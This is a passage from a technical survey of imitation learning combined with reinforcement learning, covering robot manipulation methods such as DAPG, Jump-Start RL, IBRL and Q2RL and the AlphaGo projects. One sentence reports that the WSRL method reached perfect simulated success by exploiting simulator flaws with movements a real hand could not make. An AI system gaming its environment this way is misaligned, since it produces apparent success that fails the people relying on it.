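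Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded runs and their rewards, without further practice. One such method, BCQ, beat plain cloning on data from partly trained programs, lifting a cube in 91 per cent of trials against 65 per cent for cloning. With one operator's demonstrations of the nut task, however, BCQ succeeded in only 50 per cent of trials and another offline method, CQL, in 5 per cent. Both also did worse than cloning on a mixed set of 200 human demonstrations, half of which ended with the can thrown outside the bin, even though the rewards marked these as failures.

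### Why validation error can mislead

Mandlekar and colleagues tested each clone at many points during training, with 50 runs each time, and reported the best result. An engineer may have to choose a version without testing them all. Choosing the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations gave success rates 10 to 100 per cent below the best, in relative terms, and taking the last version did no better.

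A held-out demonstration is another run by the instructor. At each step, the test compares the clone's action with the instructor's, then moves to the state the instructor reached next. Even if the clone would have missed the cup, the next state shows the cup in the gripper. The test therefore measures the clone's mistakes in states the instructor visited, but not the consequences of those mistakes. Misleading cues also remain reliable in held-out recordings. The brake light is still on whenever the driver is braking, so a clone that relies on it scores well.

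Validation error averaged over all steps can also rank a clone that fails above one that succeeds. Suppose a task has 400 steps, and in ten of them the gripper must be positioned around an object to within 5 millimetres. A clone that is off by 2 millimetres at every step succeeds. A clone that is off by 1 millimetre at 390 steps and by 20 millimetres at the ten positioning steps misses the object, but its average error is lower, at about 1.5 millimetres.

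Validation is more informative under the conditions Foster and colleagues studied, where the learner can copy its instructor and training uses the logarithmic loss. Otherwise, researchers have to run the clone, which is slow on a real robot and gives noisy results when there are few attempts. For example, Mandlekar and colleagues' real robot moved a can successfully in 22 of 30 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 86 per cent for the true success rate.

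### Larger and more varied datasets

Larger datasets generally reduce failures. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found on three simulated tasks that the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, so each further reduction of the same size takes more demonstrations than the last. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, cutting it from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would take 100 times as many. The paper also found that the number needed rose steeply as the tasks required more precision. Its demonstrations came from scripts and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so results with human demonstrations may follow a less regular pattern.

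*RoboManipBaselines* (2025) trained three kinds of cloned policy on five simulated tasks and found that success often did not rise steadily with more demonstrations, and sometimes fell. The paper suggests that a small number of demonstrations can be enough for a single task, and that the greater variety of movements in a larger set does not necessarily help.

According to the overview in *Teach and Grow* (2026), large imitation experiments show roughly power-law gains from more demonstrations, environments and kinds of object, and demonstrations in new conditions often help more than repeated ones in the same condition. An engineer with time for 1,000 demonstrations might therefore do better to record ten in each of 100 combinations of room and object than 100 in each of ten.

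Such data close more of the gap on some tests than on others. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tests its robots only in environments and on objects absent from training, a stricter test than new runs in a familiar room. It also gives partial credit for completed stages, so a robot that always picks up the bottle but never pours can still score well above zero. Even a varied dataset may leave out a change that matters. Gao and colleagues note that a robot may recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to reach where another can.

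*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports uneven gains from adding demonstrations. The researchers trained clones to handle and insert a parcel with a robot hand, using sets of 50, 100 or 297 demonstrations that each covered the same range of speeds. At normal speed, the success rate rose from 27 to 44 to 100 per cent as the sets grew. At double speed, it showed no clear relation to the number of demonstrations, although the instructor still succeeded 84 per cent of the time. An engineer who tested only at normal speed would have concluded that more data had closed the gap between the clone and the instructor.

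Cloned policies can also be improved by using the existing demonstrations while the robot acts. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) present a method that looks up the demonstrated states most similar to the robot's current state. For each one, a network proposes an action based on what the instructor did there and how the two states differ, and the method combines the proposals into one action. This makes the policy change more smoothly between neighbouring states. The method improved performance by 15 to 46 per cent over standard cloning on a range of simulated tasks, without any new data or labels. But the similar states all come from the instructor's runs, so the method has little relevant data to use when a mistake takes the robot far from them.

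## Experiments on starting reinforcement learning from a clone

Cloning initializes only the policy. Many reinforcement learning methods also learn a value function (the critic), and some learn a model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. In 1996, Schaal tested which of the three to initialize from demonstrations.

### Schaal's pendulum and pole

In the pendulum task, each trial lasted 60 seconds. Schaal measured how long the pendulum spent in the upper half of its circle, and more than 45 seconds meant that the learner could both swing it up and balance it. Pretraining the policy on the demonstrations sped up learning to swing the pendulum up, but not learning to balance it. Pretraining only the model made no difference, because learning the values took much longer than learning the model. Fitting the value function to the demonstrations didn't help either.

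Schaal attributed these results to poor coverage of the state space. An engineer can fit a policy or a model directly to recorded examples, but the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. Five demonstrations contain little information about states such as a pendulum arriving at the top too fast.

Schaal then added mental rehearsal, in which the learner ran five simulated trials after every real one, using the model instead of the pendulum. If the model came from the demonstrations, two or three real trials were enough for a good swing-up and stable balancing. Rehearsal also made learning from scratch much faster. It lets the learner visit states missing from the demonstrations without using real trials.

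Coverage matters less if one simple rule works in every state. A good policy for balancing a nearly upright pole on a cart multiplies the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed by one constant each and adds the results. Schaal estimated the four constants from a 30-second demonstration in simulation, then adjusted them with reinforcement learning. After about two minutes of practice, the policy was practically optimal, and the pole never fell. The constants changed a great deal in that time, with the one for the pole's angle growing from about 19 to 83. But the method works only if the starting policy can already keep the pole up.

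In Schaal's experiment, a real robot arm needed 10 to 20 trials to learn to balance a pole from scratch, but only one trial after a 30-second human demonstration. Schaal used the demonstration to prepare a model of the pole's physics rather than the policy, because the physics are the same whoever holds the pole, while a policy fitted to people's visible movements may drop it. The method worked with many different poles and with demonstrations from anyone in the laboratory. This is good evidence that demonstrations can speed up reinforcement learning, but the robot did not start from a clone.

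### How a clone loses its skill

A good starting policy can get worse as soon as reinforcement learning begins. Uchendu and Xiao (2022) show this in *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* with a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way through a maze. They trained a policy on recorded runs, then continued with an *actor-critic* method, in which a critic's estimates determine how the policy (the "actor") changes. The critic started with random parameters, and the policy's return dropped immediately and did not recover.

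The recorded runs came from other programs, and the starting policy was not a clone of a person, but the same thing can happen to a clone. Suppose a robot's gripper is around a cup. The clone closes the gripper 90 per cent of the time and opens it otherwise. Closing it leads to success in 80 per cent of runs, and opening it never does. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in state s.

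1. The critic's first estimates are arbitrary. It might rate closing at 0.1 and opening at 0.3, when the correct values are 0.8 and 0.
2. The algorithm makes the action with the higher estimate more probable, so the gripper opens more often.
3. The robot misses the cup more often, and fewer runs earn a reward.
4. The critic trains on these runs. It sees many failures and few successes, so it gets little evidence that closing the gripper is worth 0.8.
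5. One network chooses the actions in every state, so these updates also change the policy's behaviour elsewhere in the task. By the time the critic's estimates are accurate, the policy may no longer succeed at all, and no other part of the system has kept a copy of the clone.

Some methods are less vulnerable to errors in the critic. In the simple policy gradient, the update has the weight G − v(s), where G is the return the run actually produced and v(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s. An error in v(s) shifts the weight of every action in that state by the same amount, so its effect on the update cancels out on average. Critic errors cause more trouble when the critic's estimates replace actual returns. Consistent with this, *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes cloned starts as effective for methods that search directly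 for a policy but generally ineffective for methods that depend on a critic.

Training the critic on the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins can work poorly, because a critic needs examples of both good and bad actions, and engineers usually keep only successful demonstrations. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), Dodeja, Biza and colleagues trained Cal-QL, a method that learns values from recorded data, on 50 successful demonstrations of a robot arm inserting a peg. The resulting policy succeeded in 10 or 20 per cent of attempts, depending on how it chose its actions, while a clone trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 70 per cent.

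Engineers can also warm up the critic by running the starting policy unchanged for a while and training the critic on the results before they update the policy. Uchendu and colleagues used 100,000 steps of such runs in a stronger baseline to compare with their own method. Unlike the demonstrations, these runs include failures. However, the critic's values for actions that the starting policy doesn't take are still guesses, and an overestimate can again make the policy replace actions that work with worse ones.

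### Keeping a cloning loss during practice

Another way to protect the clone is to continue training on the demonstrations while reinforcement learning runs. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, did this with a simulated five-fingered hand that has 24 joints. They called their algorithm DAPG, short for demonstration augmented policy gradient. It starts from a clone and changes the policy's parameters in the direction

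Σ ∇ ln π(a | s) A(s, a) + w Σ ∇ ln π(a | s)

The first sum runs over the learner's own states and actions. The *advantage*, A(s, a), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The second sum runs over the demonstrations and is the gradient of the cloning objective. The weight w is 0.1 × 0.95^k times the largest advantage in the learner's latest runs, where k is the number of updates so far. After 50 updates, 0.95^k has fallen to about 0.08, so the demonstrations have little influence by the time the learner may outperform the instructor.

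The cloning term matters because a policy may use different parts of a demonstration at different stages of training. In the hammering task, the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations showed how to hit the nail, but this was of little use until the learner could hold the hammer properly. If the demonstrations had served only to produce the starting policy, that information would have been lost by the time the learner could use it.

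For three of the tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset gave 25 demonstrations each. The fourth, turning a pen in the hand, was hard for people to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning provided the demonstrations. The clones usually failed on their own. The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90 per cent success.

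| Task | DAPG, rewarded only for completing the task | From scratch, with hand-designed rewards for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 5.8 | 98 |
| Hammer in a nail | 6.1 | 50 |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16 |
| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 |

When the learner started from scratch and was rewarded only for completing the task, it never learned the first three tasks and needed 322 hours to learn the pen task. The comparison measures the combined effect of the cloned start and the cloning term, so it doesn't separate out the term's contribution.

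Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that policies trained with demonstrations coped better with objects of a different size or weight, which they attribute to the robustness of human strategies. Changes in starting position caused more difficulty. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) repeated the ball task with the original demonstrations. The policy succeeded in over 95 per cent of trials within the 30-centimetre-wide area where it had practised, but in only 69 per cent across the full 50-centimetre width. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) moved the algorithm from simulation to real robot hands, where it also sped up learning.

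*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) applies the cloning loss selectively, because a cloning loss that never fades would hold the learner back wherever the demonstrations are poor. For each demonstrated state, the critic estimates the value of the demonstrated action and of the action the learner would take. The cloning loss counts only if the demonstrated action has the higher estimate. Each training step uses 1,024 examples from the learner's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations.

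Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with 100 demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. One task was to slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The learner could still use the others, because the algorithm also stores each run as if the goal had been where the puck ended up. Another task was to stack up to six blocks. They report that their method learned about ten times faster than reinforcement learning without demonstrations, solved tasks that neither reinforcement learning nor cloning could solve alone, and often did better than the demonstrator. The filter relies on the critic, so an untrained critic may switch off the cloning loss in states where the learner still needs it.

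### The KL penalty

A KL penalty protects the clone without using the demonstrations again. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the clone as the reference policy π_ref, and the learner maximises its expected return minus β times the sum, over the states it visits, of

KL(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The sum in the formula runs over all actions. KL(s) is zero if the two policies give the same probabilities in state s, and grows as the probabilities diverge. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for changing the policy.

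Suppose the clone goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A learner that changes to 0.5 for each has a KL of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If it swaps the two probabilities, the KL is about 1.76. For a single decision with reward r(a), the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

π(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If going right earns 1 and going left earns 0, the learner should go right about 45 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. A high β therefore preserves the clone's mistakes along with its skills, while a low β gives little protection against a bad critic.

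The formula also shows why coverage still matters. If the clone gives an action zero probability, π(a) is also zero, however large the reward. If the clone gives it a probability of one in a million, a reward of 1 at β = 0.1 raises that probability to only about 2 per cent.

The cloning loss applies to the states in the demonstrations, where the instructor's actions are known, while the KL penalty applies to the states the learner visits, which may include many that no demonstration contains. The clone's probabilities in those unfamiliar states are only guesses, but the penalty pulls the learner towards them just as strongly. One advantage of the penalty is that it requires only the clone, not the data used to train it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used such a penalty, and the method is common in training language models.

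With both the cloning loss and the KL penalty, the engineer must choose how strongly to restrain changes to the policy. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh point out in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that finding a good setting by trial and error may be infeasible on a real robot. Both methods also use the same network for imitation and reinforcement learning, although each may work better with a different network. Keeping the clone as a separate policy that reinforcement learning never changes avoids these problems.

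### Letting the clone take the opening steps

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, the clone is a fixed guide. It acts for the first h steps of each run, and a second policy, the learner, acts for the rest.

1. The engineers measure how many steps the guide needs on average to complete the task, and set h to that number.
2. The guide takes the first h steps, the learner finishes the run, and the algorithm trains the learner on the result.
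3. When the two together perform well enough, the engineers reduce h, so that the learner takes over earlier.
4. This continues until h is zero and the learner does the whole task alone.

On the ten-by-ten grid, a learner that moves at random reaches the goal within 18 moves about once in 1.4 million runs. If the guide makes the first 16 moves of the demonstrated route, the learner has to find only the last two, and random moves succeed once in 16 runs. Once it has learned those, the guide can stop two moves earlier, and the learner again has only two new moves to find. The critic also begins with states close to the reward, whose values are easiest to learn.

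Uchendu and colleagues prove that a suitable guide can greatly reduce the number of runs a learner needs. If the learner explores by occasionally choosing random actions, that number may grow exponentially with the length of the task, but with the guide it grows only as a power of the length. A guide is suitable if it visits each state at least 1/C times as often as the best policy does, for some constant C that isn't too large, even if its actions there are wrong. This condition concerns only states, because the learner finds the actions itself, whereas the coverage condition that Wagenmaker and colleagues set for a cloned start is about actions.

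The main test with cloned guides used a simulated robot arm that received camera images and trained for up to 100,000 steps. The harder of the two tasks was to pick a particular object out of several. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Demonstrations | Clone alone | Reinforcement learning with demonstrations in its training data | Reinforcement learning with the clone as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
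| 20 | 5 | 29 | 54 |
| 200 | 16 | 44 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 15 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 48 | 27 | 55 |

The clone improved steadily with more demonstrations, but the learner it guided did about equally well with 20 as with 20,000. Even a guide that succeeds only one time in twenty can evidently bring the arm to useful places. (AW-Opt, a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning, did as well as the guided learner with 20,000 demonstrations, but reached only 42 to 44 per cent with fewer.)

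A further comparison tested choosing h at random for each run instead of reducing it gradually. The gradual schedule was faster early in training, but both versions ended at about the same level. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the benefit may come mostly from the states the guide reaches and less from the order in which the learner meets them.

The other comparison used mazes, where the guide came from reinforcement learning on recorded data. The learner started either as a copy of the guide, including its critic, or from scratch. In a medium-sized maze with 100,000 recorded steps, the copies scored about 16 out of 100 on average, and the learners that started from scratch scored about 82. With a million recorded steps, there was little difference. Using a policy as a guide can therefore work better than copying its parameters when recorded data are limited.

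A bad guide can do harm. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a small maze. It uses up the opening steps of each run, so the learner may take longer than it would by exploring at random.

### Starting episodes along demonstrated paths

No guide is necessary in a simulator, because the engineer can place the learner directly in any state. Nair and colleagues started some of their training runs from randomly chosen points in the demonstrations, and report that this improved and sped up learning considerably. But their learner also had a cloning loss, which raises the question of how much each contributes.

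Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Sampling to Guide Universal Manipulation RL*, tested this with a small spherical robot that had to move a larger ball between arbitrary positions, for instance by pressing it against a wall. An optimisation program computed thousands of successful paths to serve as demonstrations. When training runs began in random states, the final policy succeeded in 40 per cent of tests on average, with large differences between repetitions. Starting the runs at random points along the computed paths raised the success rate to 80 per cent, and adding a cloning loss did not change it further.

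The pattern was the same in a much harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to move the ball with any part of its body. Success rose from 0.1 per cent with random starts to about 5 per cent with starts along the paths, and the cloning loss again made no clear difference. Toussaint and colleagues conclude that the paths helped mainly by showing which states lie between a start and a goal, and that the actions in them mattered little.

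They also tried to find intermediate states without computing any paths. They took a point between the start and the goal and looked up the most similar state in a large collection of physically possible ones. When training began close to the goal and gradually moved further away, this worked slightly better than the paths for the small robot, with 83 per cent success. For the arm it worked about half as well as the paths, so real paths appear to be more valuable when the intermediate states are hard to guess.

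This result may not apply to human demonstrations. The optimisation program planned each movement in advance, without reacting to what happened along the way, whereas the final policies gave the ball brief pushes and corrected their mistakes. That may be why copying the planned actions helped little, and the actions of a person who watches the ball and responds to it could be more useful to copy. Still, the result agrees with the finding that a guide's states matter more than their order, and with Schaal's explanation of the pendulum results.

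### Letting clone and learner each propose an action

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh's method, usually called IBRL, keeps the frozen clone available throughout a run, so it can help with a difficult step near the end, unlike a guide that acts only at the start. At each step, the clone and the learner both propose an action, and the robot carries out the one the critic values more highly.

The clone also helps to train the critic. Such critics learn from a target that combines the latest reward with the estimated value of the next state. IBRL uses the better of the two proposals there too:

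target = r + γ max[Q(s′, a_clone), Q(s′, a_learner)]

Here s′ is the next state. Suppose the robot has just moved its gripper into position around a cup. The learner's policy doesn't yet close the gripper at this point, so a target based on its action alone would give the position no value. The clone proposes closing the gripper, and including that proposal gives the position a high value as soon as the critic has learned that closing the gripper leads to reward. When Hu and colleagues removed this part of the method, performance dropped even more than when they stopped the clone from proposing actions during practice.

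IBRL needs no schedule for reducing the clone's influence, because the critic stops selecting the clone's actions once the learner's are better. The clone and the learner can also use different networks. In tests, a deep image network made the best clone, but a shallower one worked better for reinforcement learning. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, with 50 human demonstrations, IBRL was the only method that learned the task from camera images within 500,000 steps. The two alternatives, one of which kept a cloning loss, stayed below 60 per cent success.

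In theory, IBRL can get stuck. If the critic assigns too low a value to the learner's better action, the robot never tries that action and so never collects the data that would correct the estimate. A softer version avoids this by choosing between the two proposed actions at random, with a higher probability for the one with the higher estimated value.

The critic in IBRL also starts with random estimates. To make it favour the clone's actions early on, the engineers include the demonstrations in its training data. An engineer who got the clone from someone else may not have those demonstrations. Dodeja and colleagues' method, Q2RL, instead estimates the values of the clone's actions from the clone itself.

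They assume that the instructor chooses better actions more often, in proportion to e^(Q(s, a)/α), where α is a constant. If the clone has copied these probabilities, then

ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a)/α − ln Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging both sides over the clone's actions gives −H(s) = V(s)/α − ln Z(s). H(s) is the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the clone spreads its choices, and V(s) is the average return from state s. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z(s) and leaves

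Q(s, a) = V(s) + α ln π(a | s) + α H(s)

The clone supplies the last two terms. To estimate V(s), the engineers run the clone, typically 30 to 100 times, and train a network to predict the returns. If the clone chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33, so with α = 1 the common action has a value of V + 0.22 and the rare one has a value of V − 1.98. These differences cancel out when weighted by how often the clone takes each action, as they should.

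The assumption is strong because it implies that every habit is a sign of quality. If an instructor habitually goes right, going right looks better than an equally short route. Dodeja and colleagues added random noise to clones' actions to test what happens when the assumption is violated. Performance dropped at first but recovered during practice.

Q2RL then uses two critics that both start with these estimates. One stays frozen and scores the actions the clone proposes, while the other continues to learn and scores the learner's. Performance fell sharply when a single critic scored both. Starting the learning critic from random values made little difference to the final result, but Dodeja and colleagues kept the estimates because starting from them makes the robot's first movements safer.

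In simulations without demonstrations in the training data, IBRL learned almost nothing on three tasks that involved moving objects with a robot arm, while Q2RL improved on the clone in all three. The results were closer when the training data included demonstrations. On the nut task, IBRL succeeded 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Q2RL. IBRL reached only 3 per cent on moving a can using camera images, but Hu and colleagues had solved that task with IBRL using a different image network, so part of the difference comes from how the experimenters set up IBRL.

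A higher success rate isn't always what an engineer wants. In a simulated door-opening task, the WSRL method succeeded every time and the Q2RL method succeeded 87 per cent of the time. But WSRL learned to exploit flaws in the simulator with movements a real hand could not make, while Q2RL stayed close to the demonstrated way of grasping the handle.

### Results on real robots

Within a few hours on real robot arms, both methods have improved policies cloned from human demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent, each from 20 trials.

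| Task | Demonstrations | Clone | After reinforcement learning | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block that starts partly out of view | 10 | 0 | 95 | IBRL |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 30 | 65 | 85 | IBRL |
| Insert a peg | 50 | 70 | 100 | Q2RL |
| Pick up a pipe and fit it into a joint | 100 | 20 | 75 | Q2RL |
| Collect parts from two rearranged bins | 50 | 35 | 70 | Q2RL |

With so few trials, the improvement on the cloth could be luck, but the larger improvements on other tasks are unlikely to be. The cloth was also the hardest of Hu and colleagues' tasks for reinforcement learning, because small differences in grip change how it falls. The better of the two alternative methods reached only 35 per cent after the same amount of practice, well below the clone it was supposed to improve on.

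In the block and bin tasks, practice filled in states that the demonstrations left out. None of the ten block demonstrations began with the block at the edge of the camera's view, and the clone failed every time the block started there. In the bin task, the clone had learned with one part in each bin. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time in that arrangement, but only 35 per cent of the time with two parts per bin in new positions. After practice, the robot typically used the clone's actions to move between the bins and the learner's to grasp the parts. In the pipe task, it tended to use the clone's actions for picking up and aligning, and the learner's for the final insertion.

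IBRL succeeded 95 per cent of the time on the peg, nearly as often as Q2RL, but never succeeded with the pipe or the rearranged bins. While learning to insert the peg, IBRL twice pressed so hard against the board that the arm shut down, which did not happen with Q2RL. Q2RL keeps a small cloning loss, which sometimes prevents perfect scores but makes the movements smoother. People still had to reset the scene after each attempt and tell the robot when it had succeeded. Q2RL also needs a clone that provides the probability of its actions, which diffusion policies don't do by default.

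Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used practice to improve a much larger policy, π*0.6 (2025), which acts on camera images and written instructions. The training data combine demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who take over when it goes wrong. A learned value function marks each recorded action as better or worse than expected. The policy then trains on all the data by supervised learning, with this mark as an extra input. When the robot is in use, engineers set the mark to "better". An inaccurate value function can mislabel actions, but unlike in actor-critic methods, it can't directly push the policy towards untried ones. The company reports that the robot learned to fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure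 rate.

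## Game-playing systems in Go, StarCraft and Minecraft

Between 2016 and 2022, three large projects, AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Video PreTraining, trained models to imitate human players and then improved them with reinforcement learning. A fourth program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo. Full training runs required too much computation to repeat many times, so the comparisons within these projects are less well controlled than the laboratory experiments.

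### AlphaGo's clone

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. The same estimate for chess is 10^123.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer network to predict the human move in 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an internet server. On held-out positions, the network predicted 57.0 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier network. A wrong prediction isn't necessarily a bad move, because a position may have several good ones. In an internal tournament, the network earned a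 rating of 1,517 without looking ahead, while Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, earned 1,298. On this scale, a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning 79 per cent of games.

Although validation error was often a poor guide to performance in robotics, small gains in accuracy in predicting moves went with large gains in playing strength in Go. A network that predicted 55.9 per cent of moves correctly won 67 per cent of its games against one that predicted 55.4 per cent.

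DeepMind then copied the clone's parameters into a second network and trained it for a day with a simple policy gradient. This network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then won more than 80 per cent of games against the clone and 85 per cent against Pachi. Silver and colleagues compare its record against Pachi with the 11 per cent won by an earlier supervised network. Much of that improvement came from better cloning, however, since the tournament ratings imply that AlphaGo's clone would itself have won nearly 80 per cent. The games between the two networks measure how much reinforcement learning added to the clone, but not how far reinforcement learning would have got from a random start.

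### Learning to predict the winner

AlphaGo also needed a critic, the *value network*, to estimate who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained one on the human games, labelling every position with the winner of its game. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data but 0.37 on the test data, because the network had memorised the games. Each game supplied about 180 positions, which all shared one result and differed from one to the next by a single stone. The 30 million positions therefore contained only 160,000 separate results, and a network could predict the winner by identifying the game instead of evaluating the position.

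To avoid this, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and used one position from each:

1. The program picked a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. The clone played both sides until move U − 1.
3. The program made move U at random from the legal moves.
4. The policy trained by reinforcement learning played both sides to the end.
5. The position just after the random move went into the training set, labelled with the winner.

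The clone and the random move varied the positions, and the stronger policy made the results reflect better play. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the network had memorised very little. There were far too few human games to do the same with them, because taking one position from each would have left only 160,000 examples.

### The clone as a guide for search

During a match, AlphaGo looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations of the game. At each position in a continuation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

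Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, N is the number of times it has tried the move, and P is the probability the clone gives the move. If the clone gives one move a probability of 40 per cent and another 0.1 per cent, and their Q values are equal, the search tries the first move about 400 times before it tries the second. The program may therefore have to play before the search has tried a good move with a very low P.

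AlphaGo evaluates a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, in which a fast, simple policy plays the game to the end.

AlphaGo played better when the values of P came from the clone than when they came from the policy trained by reinforcement learning, even though that policy beat the clone four times out of five. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move. This conjecture fits the later finding that a policy can become more reliable while its coverage gets worse. A search can discard bad moves, but it may never examine a good move that the policy left out. The value network, however, did better when trained on the stronger policy's games than on the clone's.

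The tournament also included versions of AlphaGo with parts missing.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the cloned network | 2,077 |
| Cloned network alone, without search | 1,517 |

Removing the cloned network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing either of the other parts. But this doesn't measure how much AlphaGo depended on human players, because all five versions relied on human moves. The version without the cloned network guided its search with a simpler policy, similar to the rollout policy, that was also trained on human games. Its value network was trained on games played by the cloned network and its successor.

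In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for training without expert data, because it can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and may limit how good a program that learns from it can become. Their program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, starts with random parameters and learns only from games against itself.

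A single network gives both a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. In each position, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by this network, then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. These frequencies, π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities. After the game, the network trains to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

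where z is +1 or −1 for the actual result. (There is also a small penalty on large parameters.) For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2, but the search finds that B leads to better positions and tries it 1,000 times and A 400 times. The network's new targets are then 0.625 for B and 0.25 for A. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better targets.

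The second term is the cloning objective, except that the search provides the labels instead of an instructor. As in DAgger, the labeled positions are ones the program itself reaches. Unlike a human instructor, the search can keep labeling indefinitely, and its labels improve as the program learns.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. This clone predicted 54.3 per cent of professional players' moves in a separate test set, and AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 per cent. Yet AlphaGo Zero overtook the player based on the clone within 24 hours. (It is unclear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The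 text of the paper favours the clone, but the table of errors favours AlphaGo Zero, at 0.177 to 0.207.)

The clone in this comparison wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether a cloned start would have helped or harmed AlphaGo Zero. The closest evidence is a match against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts, and any of these differences could have held it back.

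The supervised network also showed that a value network can be kept from memorising games without self-play. It predicted both moves and winners, with little weight on the winners, and its error in predicting the results of the human games was 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing.

### Why Go could do without an instructor

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge AlphaGo Zero had. It had the exact rules, so it could calculate the position after any sequence of moves and score a finished game. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The researchers did not remove these advantages one at a time, so the importance of each is a matter of judgement.

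Self-play solves the problem of missing rewards. A random policy may almost never complete a long task, but when two random policies play Go, one of them wins. Every game therefore provides a result to learn from, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

Exact rules make the search possible, and the search finds better moves than a weak policy would choose on its own. AlphaGo Zero also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move had some chance of being tried. The noise partly replaced the variety that AlphaGo got from human players.

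Simulated games are also quick to generate. At 150 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games would take over nine years if played one at a time, but DeepMind finished them in three days by playing many at once. A robot that has to pick up real cups can't do this, and it has no exact rules for how a cup will slip.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that were new to them. It learned about ladders only late in training, although human beginners study these long capturing sequences early. Learning from human games is evidently one way to reach strong play, and a program that learns another way may learn things in a different order.

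### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. It allows self-play but lacks some of Go's other advantages. Each player sees only part of the map, there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions. Calderone, Keet and colleagues reported in *StarCraft II* (2017) that standard reinforcement learning reached the level of a novice in small practice scenarios but made no significant progress in the full game.

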